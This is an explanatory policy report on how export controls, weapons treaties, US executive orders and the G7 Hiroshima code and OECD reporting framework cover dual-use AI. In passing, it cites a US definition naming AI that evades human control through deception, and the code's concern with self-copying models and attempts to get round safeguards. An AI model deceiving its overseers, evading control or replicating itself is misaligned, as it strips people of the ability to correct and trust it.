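# Governance gaps for dual-use AI, and how the G7 and other multilateral forums have approached them

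## What dual-use AI is and who can make rules for it

Dual-use AI has ordinary civilian uses but can also be used for military purposes or to help someone cause serious harm, such as with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. A model that checks a hospital's software for flaws could also help an attacker find flaws to exploit. Governments have long had rules for dual-use goods, chiefly export controls, which require companies to get permission before sending listed items abroad, but they wrote these rules mostly for physical equipment and materials. Since 2023 the G7, an informal group of seven wealthy democracies and the European Union, has tried to agree on measures better suited to AI, beginning with the voluntary principles of its Hiroshima AI Process. The United Nations, a series of AI summits and several national governments have made similar attempts. Much of what these efforts have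 produced is not binding, and the binding rules tend to cover only part of the problem.

### Two meanings of one term

*Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025) traces the term "dual use" to the US Office of Technology Assessment, which wanted to point out in the 1990s that the technologies behind weapons of mass destruction also had peaceful purposes. Specialists in arms control and export control still use the term in roughly this sense, for technologies with both civilian and military uses. In debates about technology and society, it has widened to cover anything with a good or harmless intended purpose and a harmful use that its makers did not intend, so hacking and election interference count even when no military is involved. Officials applying the military sense can concentrate on foreign buyers and weapons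 programmes, but under the wider sense they have to consider every user.

The EU's export control law, Regulation (EU) 2021/821, defines dual-use items as those, including software and technology, "which can be used for both civil and military purposes". The definition also covers items that could help someone design, make or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or the means of delivering them. This wording appears in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2016)616* (2016), which is filed under the number of the original proposal. Not every item that meets the definition needs an export licence. Exporters need one for the items listed in Annex I of the regulation, which include nuclear materials, electronics, sensors and lasers, and avionics, according to the official summary, EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls*. For unlisted items, the requirement depends mostly on the intended use.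 For example, it applies when the authorities have told the exporter that the goods may be used in a chemical weapon.

The United States came closer to the wider sense in October 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. The order, as the Federal Register (2023) printed it, contained a definition of a "dual-use foundation model", a foundation model being a large general-purpose model that others can adapt to many tasks. Such a model had to have at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), broad training data and a wide range of uses. It also had to perform well, or be easy to modify so that it performed well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples:

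- making it much easier for non-experts to build or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons;
- finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, against many kinds of target;
- evading human control through deception.

The last of these is not a use by anyone, military or civilian, so the term had come to mean something very different from what it meant in the export lists.

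Companies developing models that met this definition were legally required to tell the government about their training plans, who held the model's weights and how they protected them, and the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to draw out dangerous behaviour. Until the Commerce Department set more detailed criteria, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> if it was trained mainly on biological sequences.

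President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (White House, 2025). His June 2026 order, number 14409, uses a different term, "covered frontier model". According to the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their cyber abilities. The test does not cover biological weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order itself does not define the new term.

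### Why AI fits these definitions badly

Almost anything can be used for harm, as Boulanin and colleagues acknowledge. The terrorist group ISIS favoured Toyota pick-up trucks, and armies in Ukraine have flown huge numbers of commercial drones made by DJI, which opposes their military use. Boulanin and colleagues think AI differs because it lowers the skill an attacker needs, lets the attacker work at a larger scale, and might open new ways of doing harm. They cite an experiment in which generative AI designed new toxic molecules. These are good reasons to worry about AI, but they do not explain why rules written for lasers and avionics should fail to deal with it. That depends on how such rules define what they control.

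A control list describes items by type and technical properties, and items that match the description need a licence. It is hard to write a description that covers only the dangerous uses of a general-purpose model, because the same weights can be used to draft contracts, tutor students and search code for weaknesses. For example, the American order of 2026 labels some systems "covered frontier models" because of their advanced cyber abilities, but it also directs agencies to help rural hospitals and community banks obtain these models, where appropriate, to defend their networks.

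AI models are also harder to control than physical goods such as centrifuges, because they are files that can be copied and sent electronically. *Double-edged tech*, a brief from around mid-2024 by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, contrasts models, data and algorithms, which anyone can share easily, with the chips that train them, which governments can at least trace. EU law treats emailing software abroad, or making it available there online, as an export. But the EU regulation and the Wassenaar Arrangement, the main international agreement on dual-use lists, both exclude software that is generally available to the public. A developer who publishes an open-weight model worldwide may therefore face fewer export restrictions than one who sends it privately to a single foreign customer, even though nobody can recall the published copies.

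While Executive Order 14110 was still in force, the NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, found too little evidence of added risk from open weights to justify restricting their publication. It based this finding on the models and evidence available at the time, and advised the government to keep the option of restricting later models.

A model can also gain abilities after release. A lathe's specification is fixed when it leaves the factory, but users can train a model further on a small set of examples, connect it to other software or remove its refusals. The 2023 order's definition covered models that "could be easily modified" to become dangerous, even if they had technical safeguards. The Centre for Future Generations adds that safety tests can miss abilities that emerge only after testing. An approval at release therefore rests on a measurement that may soon be out of date. A count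 of training operations has the same weakness. It is easy to state and fairly easy to check, but it measures the computation used to train a model up to one point, which is at best a rough guide to what the model can later do.

The Centre found no multilateral consensus on whether advanced AI is a dual-use technology, and noted that the EU's AI Act does not apply the term to AI models.

### How the G7 works, and the bodies beside it

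The G7 has no founding treaty. It began in 1975, after the first oil crisis, when the leaders of France, the United States, Britain, Germany, Italy and Japan met at Rambouillet. Canada joined in 1976 and the European Commission in 1977. The French Foreign Ministry's *France’s action in the G7* (2026) says the group has "no legal existence, permanent secretariat or official members". The EU's status is also somewhat unclear. The French Treasury's *France’s G7 Presidency in 2026* counts it as a member, while the Malay Mail (2026) reports that it attends every summit but is not one of the core seven and never holds the presidency.

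The G7 presidency passes to a different country each January. France holds it in 2026 and the United States follows in 2027. The presiding country chooses the themes, hosts and pays for the meetings, and decides which outsiders to invite. The leaders' chief negotiators, known as sherpas, prepare the summit, while ministers work in separate tracks. France set up seven tracks for 2026, covering foreign affairs, development, trade, finance, digital, environment and home affairs, with almost sixty working groups among them. A model that could both help design a pathogen and break into a power grid would plausibly concern the digital, foreign and home affairs ministers at once, and the G7 has no permanent office to continue the work when the presidency changes. Kirton (2026), of the G7 Research Group in Toronto, reports a proposal by Victor Cha, John Hamre and John Ikenberry to create a permanent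 secretariat and admit Australia, South Korea and perhaps Spain.

G7 decisions are not legally binding. According to the German Federal Ministry of Health's *The Group of Seven*, other countries and international organisations still look to them because of the members' political and economic weight. The group can also start institutions that outlast a single presidency. The French Foreign Ministry credits G7 summits with creating the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. That is a precedent for the G7 to do more on AI than issue declarations.

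Other bodies have staff, members or powers that the G7 lacks. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has 38 member countries and a permanent staff, and it runs the questionnaire in which developers describe how they apply the G7's Hiroshima code. Its own AI principles are recommendations. The United Nations includes nearly every state, among them China and Russia. Its General Assembly can only recommend rules on AI to governments. The Security Council can impose duties on all member states, but any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution. Export-control groups such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, with 42 participating countries, agree on lists of sensitive items, and each government then grants or refuses licences under its own law.

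### Law, declaration, chair's statement, pledge

These bodies publish many documents, and the titles don't reliably show their legal force. Binding law means a treaty in force between states, or a domestic statute, regulation or order that imposes duties. An exporter who ignores the EU regulation, for example, breaks the law. Binding rules can still be short-lived, as Order 14110 and its reporting duties lasted less than fifteen months.

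Governments that agree to a declaration approve its wording without taking on a legal obligation. The UN's International Law Commission has been working out how to distinguish such texts from binding agreements. Fife (2026), in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, presented its drafting committee's provisional definition: a written agreement between states, international organisations or both that "as such" creates no rights or obligations under international law. The committee chose the words "as such" because a text of this kind can still have legal relevance. Some members noted, for example, that it may count as evidence of how states understand a treaty they have already signed.

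A chair's statement needs even less agreement, since the presiding country issues it in its own name. This can be useful when members disagree, as they did at the 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada. Global News' *G7 leaders agree on AI adoption, critical minerals, but not Ukraine* (2025) reported that the United States wanted weaker language on Ukraine than the other members proposed, so no joint statement emerged. Canada planned to put the stronger wording in its chair's statement, which required no consensus. Yet Kirton (2025), in *The Significant Performance of the G7's 2025 Kananaskis Summit*, wrote that evening of seven communiqués and a chair's summary "with text agreed by all members". The two accounts are hard to reconcile. Unless a chair's text itself records that all members agreed, it is safer to treat it as the chair's view.

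Companies also make pledges, such as to test a model before releasing it. Fife's committee deliberately excluded private entities from its definition, so a company's pledge does not count even as a non-binding international agreement. Unless a law or contract makes the pledge binding, a company that breaks it mainly risks its reputation.

### Six questions for finding a gap

A governance gap is a use, actor or risk that no rule covers, or that is covered by a rule that lacks a duty, information, compliance checks or enforcement. The six questions below are a working way to distinguish failures that can look alike. They do not come from any treaty or agency.

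1. Is the use covered? Export law has little hold on a person who misuses a model at home, since nothing crosses a border. Forums leave holes as well. Boulanin and colleagues recount that the talks on the UN's Global Digital Compact largely passed over the weaponisation of civilian AI, because military matters lay outside their scope, while the talks on autonomous weapons kept to what armies develop.

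2. Is there a duty? Order 14110 obliged developers to report to the government. Order 14409 invites them to cooperate and expressly creates no licensing requirement, and the Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline.

3. Does an authority learn of the risk? An EU exporter who knows that an unlisted item is meant for a weapons programme must notify the authorities. One who does not know has nothing to notify, and the developer of a model with millions of users will seldom know what any one of them intends.

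4. Does anyone check? Here the newer American order does better than the old one, at least on paper. Under Order 14110 the government received test results from the companies themselves. Under Order 14409 it can have access to the model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, provided that the developer offers it.

5. Are the states that matter inside? China develops advanced AI and does not belong to the G7, so even a strict and well-enforced G7 rule would reach Chinese developers only through their business in G7 countries, or if Beijing adopted something similar.

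6. Can the rule keep pace? A fixed count of training operations ages as developers learn to get more from each one. The European Commission can amend its control list by a simplified procedure, and the National Security Agency can move its threshold as models improve. Secrecy is the price of the American method: because the benchmark is classified, outsiders may have no way of telling when the line has moved, or why.

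## Export controls and weapons treaties applied to AI

Most entries on a national dual-use list come from a shared list that governments negotiate in one of four export-control groups. The Wassenaar Arrangement is the broadest of these groups and the most relevant to computing. It succeeded COCOM, the committee through which Western states kept technology from the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. According to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, COCOM's 17 members negotiated a successor between November 1993 and December 1995, when governments also wanted to ease Russia's entry into the high-technology trade. Russia therefore took part from the start and, like every other member, could block changes.

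### How the Wassenaar Arrangement works

One of the participating states first proposes a new control. Government experts discuss its wording and technical limits during the year, and the plenary, which normally meets in Vienna each December, adopts it if no member objects. The control has no legal force in a country until its government writes it into national law. The United States adds new controls to its Commerce Control List, and the EU adds them to Annex I of its regulation. Britain amends its lists by regulation. Ministers laid the most recent set of amendments before Parliament on 3 November 2026, and they were due to take effect on 1 December, according to the official notice reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (2026).

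Each member makes its own licensing decisions. Members tell each other about certain transfers and refusals, but one member's refusal does not oblige the others to refuse the same buyer.

Two general notes in the dual-use list are very important for AI. The General Technology Note exempts technical knowledge in the public domain, which anyone may pass on freely. It also exempts basic scientific research, which is done mainly to understand fundamental principles and without a specific practical aim. A paper explaining a new training method is therefore outside the controls. The research exemption is less useful to a company training a commercial model, because that work has a practical aim. The General Software Note exempts publicly available software, including open weights, and mass-market software that buyers can install themselves.

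Few export control entries relate closely to AI. The Centre for Future Generations found in 2024 that the Wassenaar list covered lithography equipment, the machines that print circuits onto silicon, but thought its drafters were probably thinking of chips used in weapons. The Centre found no explicit entry for advanced AI models, or for the computing resources behind them, in any widely accepted multilateral framework.

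The control list can cover software designed for a listed purpose. According to the encyclopedia article *Wassenaar Arrangement*, members extended the controls in December 2013 to technologies connected with "intrusion software", programs that defeat a computer's defences. Security researchers complained that the wording would also cover the tools they used to study and report flaws, and the members later added exceptions for that work. The entry applies to software "specially designed" to create, deliver or control intrusion software. A general-purpose model that can write an attack does not obviously meet that test, because its developer designed it to write all kinds of code. Widening the test to anything capable of writing an attack would cover far more legitimate tools than the wording the researchers complained about.

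### Russia's veto and the lists that bypass it

The consensus rule has become a serious obstacle since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. *Dual-use and arms trade controls* (2025), a review by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), attributes the failure of several proposed list additions to a Russian veto. Russia has also obstructed the admission of new members "for some time", according to a Montenegrin government document quoted in The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025). In January 2024, American and European officials discussed a "Wassenaar minus one", which would either exclude Russia or work without it, according to a think-tank analysis summarised in the export-control trade journal WorldECR (2024).

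The Wassenaar Arrangement still functions for less contentious items. Its *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) lists updated entries on lasers, imaging sensors, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites, but no changes for AI or advanced chips.

Governments that wanted those controls have adopted them separately. On 8 September 2025, the European Commission added items to the EU control list, including quantum computers, chipmaking and chip-testing equipment, and advanced computing circuits. WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025), drawing on a European Parliament research briefing, reports that the update included technologies Russia had blocked. This was the first time since Russia's invasion of Ukraine that the Commission had acted without international consensus, according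 to a Financial Times report cited in Holland High Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual-use technologies to bypass Russian blockade* (2025).

The Commission says it cannot adopt EU-wide controls independently of the export-control groups, except on cyber-surveillance items, because the member states hold the seats in those groups. *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List* (Helder, 2025) describes the update as reflecting both decisions and commitments under the four groups. A further update in September 2026 added more chipmaking equipment and some advanced computing circuits. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reported that it also included commitments that EU states had accepted within Wassenaar. Commitments by willing members therefore seem to be enough for the Commission to update the list, even when Russia blocks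 a formal decision.

Matching national lists avoid the Wassenaar veto but do not fully replace a common list. More than half of EU member states have their own controls beyond Annex I, and the Commission has warned of an "incoherent patchwork" in which a company could move an item to a more lenient member state and export it from there. The loss of a 42-member consensus may matter less for AI hardware, because the Netherlands, Japan and the United States supply the critical chipmaking machines, so an agreement among a few governments can cover most of that market. Neither Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, nor China belongs to Wassenaar.

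### The Australia Group and the two weapons conventions

The Australia Group coordinates export controls on chemical and biological materials, roughly as Wassenaar does for conventional arms. Governments formed it in 1985, after Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran. Its members agree by consensus on lists of pathogens, toxins, chemical ingredients and production equipment, and each government then licenses its own exports. Neither Russia nor China is a member.

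The group's controls extend to software for weapons development. The Centre for Future Generations thinks these software controls might cover advanced AI indirectly, but points out that they don't specify how to monitor it. Controls on physical goods are probably more useful against AI-assisted weapons, since someone who gets a recipe from a model still needs materials and equipment. The EU's 2025 update added peptide synthesisers, which are machines that build short chains of amino acids. But a buyer who finds the same machine in their own country doesn't need an export licence.

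The two weapons conventions define what they ban much more by purpose than by lists. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids states to develop, produce or keep biological agents in types or quantities that peaceful uses cannot justify, or to help anyone else do so. This wording still applies as methods change, so a state that used an AI model to develop a pathogen for a weapon would break the convention just as one that relied entirely on human scientists would.

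Breaches of the Biological Weapons Convention are hard to discover because the convention has no verification body. States spent years negotiating an inspection protocol, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. A government that suspects another of a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where a permanent member can block action. The convention's small support unit in Geneva has no power to inspect laboratories or the AI models they use.

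The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also has a purpose test, but it provides for inspections as well. Members declare certain chemicals and plants to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which sends inspectors to check them. If an AI model proposed a toxic molecule not listed in the convention's schedules, making it for use as a weapon would still be illegal, but inspectors would have little reason to notice until someone produced it at a declared site or a government raised the alarm. The Centre for Future Generations notes that the OPCW is responsible for chemical weapons whether or not AI helped to make them. It doubts that such bodies have the expertise to assess general-purpose models, and finds it unclear whether the OPCW or an AI regulator would act first if a model were found to have a dangerous capability.

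Both conventions bind states and reach private individuals through national criminal law. Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, goes further by requiring every UN member to adopt laws against non-state actors acquiring these weapons. Someone who uses a chatbot to plan a nerve-agent attack is therefore probably committing a crime. Neither convention requires the chatbot's developer to test the model beforehand or report the results.

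### US chip controls and the rule on model weights

The United States has gone further than any multilateral control list, starting with hardware. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency responsible for dual-use exports, began requiring licences to send advanced AI chips to China. The first version of the rule covered a chip only if it was fast and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia then offered Chinese customers chips with similar processing speed but slower links to other chips.

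BIS dropped the link test a year later and relied on total processing performance (TPP). TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 16,000. The new threshold was 4,800, with a lower one of 1,600 for chips with high performance for their area. The 2023 rules also required licences for sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever the buyer was. When doubts arose about whether that requirement still applied, BIS confirmed that it did in guidance of 31 May 2026, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains.

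In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended chip licensing worldwide. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) describes the rule's three groups of countries. Eighteen partners, including every other G7 member, faced almost no restrictions. China and other countries under US arms embargoes kept the existing tight controls. Each customer elsewhere could receive up to 26.9 million units of total processing performance (TPP) a year under a licence exception, which the White House equated to about 1,700 advanced chips. Companies that passed a security review could buy up to the equivalent of 320,000 chips through 2027.

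The rule also put model weights on the American control list for the first time, as entry 4E091. The Bureau of Industry and Security described the targets as "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". The entry covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the figure Executive Order 14110 had used for reporting, and officials would review licence applications with a presumption of denial. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) adds that later training, such as fine-tuning, counted towards the total. Transfers to users in partner countries could qualify for an exception.

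The entry was less rigid than a plain count of operations. It excluded closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, so the threshold would rise as open models improved. It could also apply to weights produced abroad if the developer had trained them on American-controlled chips. According to the unofficial copy of the regulation in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), BIS extended the control to foreign-made versions that had been further trained or compressed.

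Chip and AI companies objected that the rule would stifle development, and EU officials worried about the EU's access to chips. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. A draft replacement for the hardware rules went to other agencies for comment in late February 2026 but soon disappeared from the government's tracking system, according to Tom's Hardware's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*. The formal repeal came on 19 November 2026, when entry 4E091, which BIS had never enforced, came off the control list.

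In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) relaxed its licensing policy for chip sales to China. Officials would now review applications case by case, instead of presuming refusal, for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, such as Nvidia's H200. The new TPP ceiling was more than four times the 2023 licensing threshold. The conditions listed in ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* include keeping the total performance exported below half of what American customers receive. Applicants must also describe how the buyer will prevent military users from accessing the chips remotely.

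In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) turned to remote access more broadly. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence from anyone shipping advanced chips to an overseas data centre if they know the centre will supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or other embargoed countries. The requirement also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after the chips arrive. "Significant" means a total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12 million, counted across linked sites, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt.

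The White House's 2025 conversion implies about 15,800 TPP per chip, so 12 million TPP is roughly 760 chips. Running at full speed with 16-bit numbers, those chips would take more than four years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The threshold is therefore far below the computing power a developer would want for training a frontier model from scratch. It can also apply to companies that train smaller models or run existing ones for many users, which fits the bureau's stated concern with both training and running advanced AI.

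### One model, three transfers

Suppose an American company has a closed model trained with 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and a firm in India wants to use it. India was neither one of the eighteen partners nor under a US arms embargo.

If the developer sends the weights abroad as a file, American law treats the transfer as an export, just as it would a shipment of disks. Under the 2025 rule as written, the developer would have needed a licence and probably could not have obtained one. Now that entry 4E091 is gone, it normally needs no licence for this customer. The government can still intervene because of who receives the file or how they intend to use it, for example if the developer knows that it will go to a weapons programme. The Commerce Department also used its export powers in June 2026 to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

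If the Indian firm instead uses the model through a cloud service hosted in the United States, it sends questions and receives answers, but the weights stay in the United States. BIS advised in 2009 and 2014 that supplying computing power remotely was not an export. It took a similar view of hosted software, provided that the foreign user could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. The law firm Wiley Rein describes this history in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The 2025 rule kept this approach, and its data-centre guidelines expressly permitted access to models through a programming interface. An answer that itself contains controlled technical knowledge may be an exception, though a developer may have no practical way to spot it among millions of others.

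The November 2026 rule does not change the result for the Indian firm. If the customer had its headquarters in China and the service ran on chips in, say, Malaysia, supplying computing power above the threshold could require a licence. That licence would cover the chips, not the model. A service running entirely on chips in the United States appears to fall outside the new rule, since no chip goes abroad.

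If the developer publishes the weights, the Indian firm can download the file that the 2025 rule would have kept from it, and so can a firm in China. No licence is needed, because American export rules do not apply to published information.

| How the Indian firm gets the model | January 2025 rule, as written | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The developer sends it the weights | Licence needed, with refusal presumed | Normally no licence, unless the recipient, the intended use or a specific order triggers one |
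| It uses a cloud service hosted in the US | No licence, because the weights do not leave | No licence |
| It downloads published weights | No licence, because published information is exempt | No licence |

The publication exemption has a reasonable argument behind it, since a licence cannot keep a file from a foreign buyer who can already download it, and openly shared knowledge is valuable for research. In January 2025 the exemption also seemed to carry little risk, because open-weight models used less computation than the leading closed ones. But it depends on whether the developer chooses to publish the model, not on how dangerous the model is. Neither publishing a model nor offering it through a cloud service requires a licence, although the cloud service leaves the developer best able to watch for misuse and cut off a customer.

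### The argument over chip controls

Supporters of export controls concentrate on chips, which are easier to trace than weights. A large training run needs thousands of them, and only a few companies make the best ones. Figures from early 2026 suggest that access to American chips still mattered a great deal to China. *BIS Reverses Course* (2026), a post by the data-centre services company Introl, reports an analysis by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Analysts expected Chinese factories to make the equivalent of about 390,000 H200 chips that year. Exports of 850,000 H200s under the relaxed American policy would roughly triple the supply, and the think tank judged them sufficient to train models at least as good as the best American ones of the time. These figures are projections of what the policy might allow, not actual deliveries. They support the case for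 restricting China's supply, but also show how far Washington was prepared to loosen the restrictions.

Controls on chipmaking equipment are meant to prolong China's chip shortage by limiting what Chinese factories can produce. Chen and Tozzi (2026) argue in *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* that the United States must get its partners to cooperate to keep China from obtaining equipment critical to its military ambitions. An American ban has little effect if Dutch or Japanese suppliers can sell China equivalent machines.

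Smuggling weakens the case for export controls. In November 2026, BIS cited an unacceptable risk of diversion when it extended chip licensing to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, though that designation doesn't measure how many chips are diverted. Russia's experience gives an idea of how goods evade controls. After one large attack in October 2025, President Zelensky said that the 549 weapon systems used in it contained nearly 103,000 foreign-made components, many from countries that restrict such sales. WorldECR describes chains of intermediaries in China, Hong Kong, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. AI servers are bulkier and far more expensive than most drone parts, so the proportion smuggled may differ, but a dealer can still name a false final customer. Until November 2026, a Chinese company could more simply rent controlled chips in a third country without anyone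 needing an export licence for the service.

Substitution is a slower problem for export controls. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) models how an ability becomes cheaper to reproduce after a developer first demonstrates it, as hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads. More actors then find it worth acquiring. On this account, a fixed limit on chips delays them, but the delay shrinks as costs fall. Open models offer another substitute, because a user who downloads one avoids the cost of training. *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* (Daniels and Dohmen, 2026) recommends recalibrating export controls while giving more support to American open models, so that China does not gain influence by default through its own.

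The controls also burden countries that Washington needs as partners. The Dutch company ASML had already accepted limits on selling its most advanced lithography machines to China. In October 2023, the United States unilaterally extended its controls to two older generations that only ASML made. WorldECR reports that this strengthened calls for a common EU position. The November 2026 rule treats companies in the five newly restricted countries unequally. A Brazilian or Singaporean cloud company needs a licence for advanced chips, while a competitor with an American parent can avoid the requirement if the exporter files reports. BIS has also threatened import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion.

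China has begun to build its own export controls. In 2023 it responded to the chip restrictions by limiting exports of minerals that manufacturers need. In October 2026 its commerce ministry announced that exporters of 40 more products, in AI, biotechnology and solar power, would have to register before shipping them, according to Law360's *China Tightens Export Controls On AI, Biotech Technologies*.

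## The G7 from Hiroshima to Montréal, 2023 to 2025

Neither export controls nor the weapons conventions require AI developers to test their models. In 2023 the G7 tried to reach developers directly. The rapid spread of generative AI prompted its leaders to launch the Hiroshima AI Process at their May summit, and by December their ministers had completed a set of principles and a code of conduct. These texts apply to developers whether or not a model crosses a border, but they are voluntary. Over the next two years the G7 put more work into getting companies to report how they follow the code than into making it stricter.

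### The code of conduct

The European Commission's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems* (2023) dates the code to 30 October 2023. G7 leaders welcomed it in a statement (G7, 2023), along with a shorter set of guiding principles, also for developers of advanced AI. *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, counts eleven principles and eleven actions in the code. G7 ministers also produced principles for "all AI actors", including organisations and people who deploy or use AI. *Documents of Achievement*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, presents these principles and the code as the main parts of a Comprehensive Policy Framework.

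President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on the same day in October that the G7 released its *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. The code has outlasted the order, even though it offers only "voluntary guidance" and the order imposed reporting duties. The code covers "the most advanced AI systems" without setting a threshold of computing power.

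The G7 seems to have thought of the Hiroshima code of conduct as a stopgap. It called on organisations to follow the code's eleven actions "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches", and it let each jurisdiction put the actions into practice in its own way. Most of the actions set out what organisations "should" do, and some merely "encourage" them. In a few places the code says that organisations "commit" to something, which is odd because governments wrote it. These commitments are pledges, which a company makes only if it endorses the code.

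The code's firmest sentence is a general statement that organisations "should not develop or deploy" advanced AI in ways that facilitate terrorism, promote criminal misuse or pose substantial risks to safety, security or human rights. The G7 called such conduct "not acceptable" but gave no test for deciding when a risk is substantial.

Under the first action, developers should test their systems at several points, particularly before release, to ensure that they "do not pose unreasonable risks". The tests should take place in secure environments and involve both company staff and independent outsiders. The code doesn't define an unreasonable risk or specify what test results should lead a developer to hold a model back.

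The code's wording is looser on specific risks. When designing their tests, organisations "commit to devote attention to the following risks as appropriate". The list starts with CBRN risks, such as AI making it easier for people, including non-state actors, to develop or acquire weapons. Next are offensive cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. The drafters recognised that these cyber capabilities also help defenders and "might be appropriate to include in a system", so a developer need not remove them. The list also includes models that copy themselves or train other models. A developer could arguably keep this commitment by considering biological weapons and concluding that its model needed no test for them.

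Under the sixth action, developers should keep model weights in "an appropriately secure environment with limited access" and run a programme to detect insider threats, in order to prevent unauthorised access and "unsanctioned release". This doesn't restrict a developer that decides to publish its weights, because that release is sanctioned, although under the first action the developer should have tested the model beforehand.

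Under the fourth action, which covers incidents, developers should "work towards responsible information sharing" with one another and, "as appropriate", with public authorities. The information includes evaluation reports, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round a model's safeguards. The G7 did not define an incident, set a deadline for reporting one or name an office to receive the reports. Unless a national law covered the case, a company that found a customer using its model to break into a water utility would have to decide for itself whom to tell and how soon.

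### Italy's presidency and the reporting framework

The G7 had promised in the code to develop ways of monitoring whether organisations followed it, and Italy took this up during its 2024 presidency. The digital working group asked the OECD to design a mechanism, in line with the ministers' Trento Declaration of 15 March (UK government, *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process*, 2024). At the Apulia summit in June, the leaders backed the plan and proposed a brand to identify companies that took part. The OECD ran a pilot that summer. It opened the finished reporting framework on 7 February 2025 (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, *Reporting Framework*). At the launch, the OECD (2025) named thirteen developers that had pledged to complete it, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

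The Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) reporting framework is a questionnaire. In *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, researchers from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology studied the first round of answers (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). They explain that any organisation that develops or deploys advanced AI may answer if it is based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group, or that has adopted the OECD's recommendation on AI. China meets none of these conditions, so organisations based there are not eligible.

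The first version of the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* had 39 questions in seven sections, covering risk identification, security, transparency, internal governance, labelling of AI-generated content, safety research and wider social benefits. Several questions were relevant to dual use. Companies had to explain how they restrict access to unreleased weights, how they deal with misuse after release and whether they share information about incidents. None of the questions mentioned CBRN weapons, even though the code lists them first among the risks to test for, so a company could answer every question in full without discussing biological risks.

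The OECD publishes each submission in full on its website under the organisation's name. Under the *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, its staff first check only whether the organisation is based in an eligible country, whether it has answered every question and whether its links work. The Secretariat "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions." The OECD may request supporting information that it does not publish. It may also remove an organisation from the list for giving inaccurate information or acting inconsistently with its report. But the published rules do not assign anyone to look for such problems, so a removal would probably depend on a journalist, a regulator or an employee exposing them.

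The G7 intended the framework to monitor the code, but in practice it is closer to a public register of what companies choose to write about themselves. The OECD stresses that listing an organisation does not mean endorsing its practices or certifying that it complies with the code.

### Who has reported

The OECD published the first 19 reports in April 2025, and six more organisations had joined by the end of that year. It opened version 2.0 on 28 May 2026, and its register shows 31 reports dated 2 October 2026 and four from November. About half of the 31 organisations with October reports were newcomers, while at least nine participants from the first version, including SoftBank and Amazon, had not filed again by the end of November.

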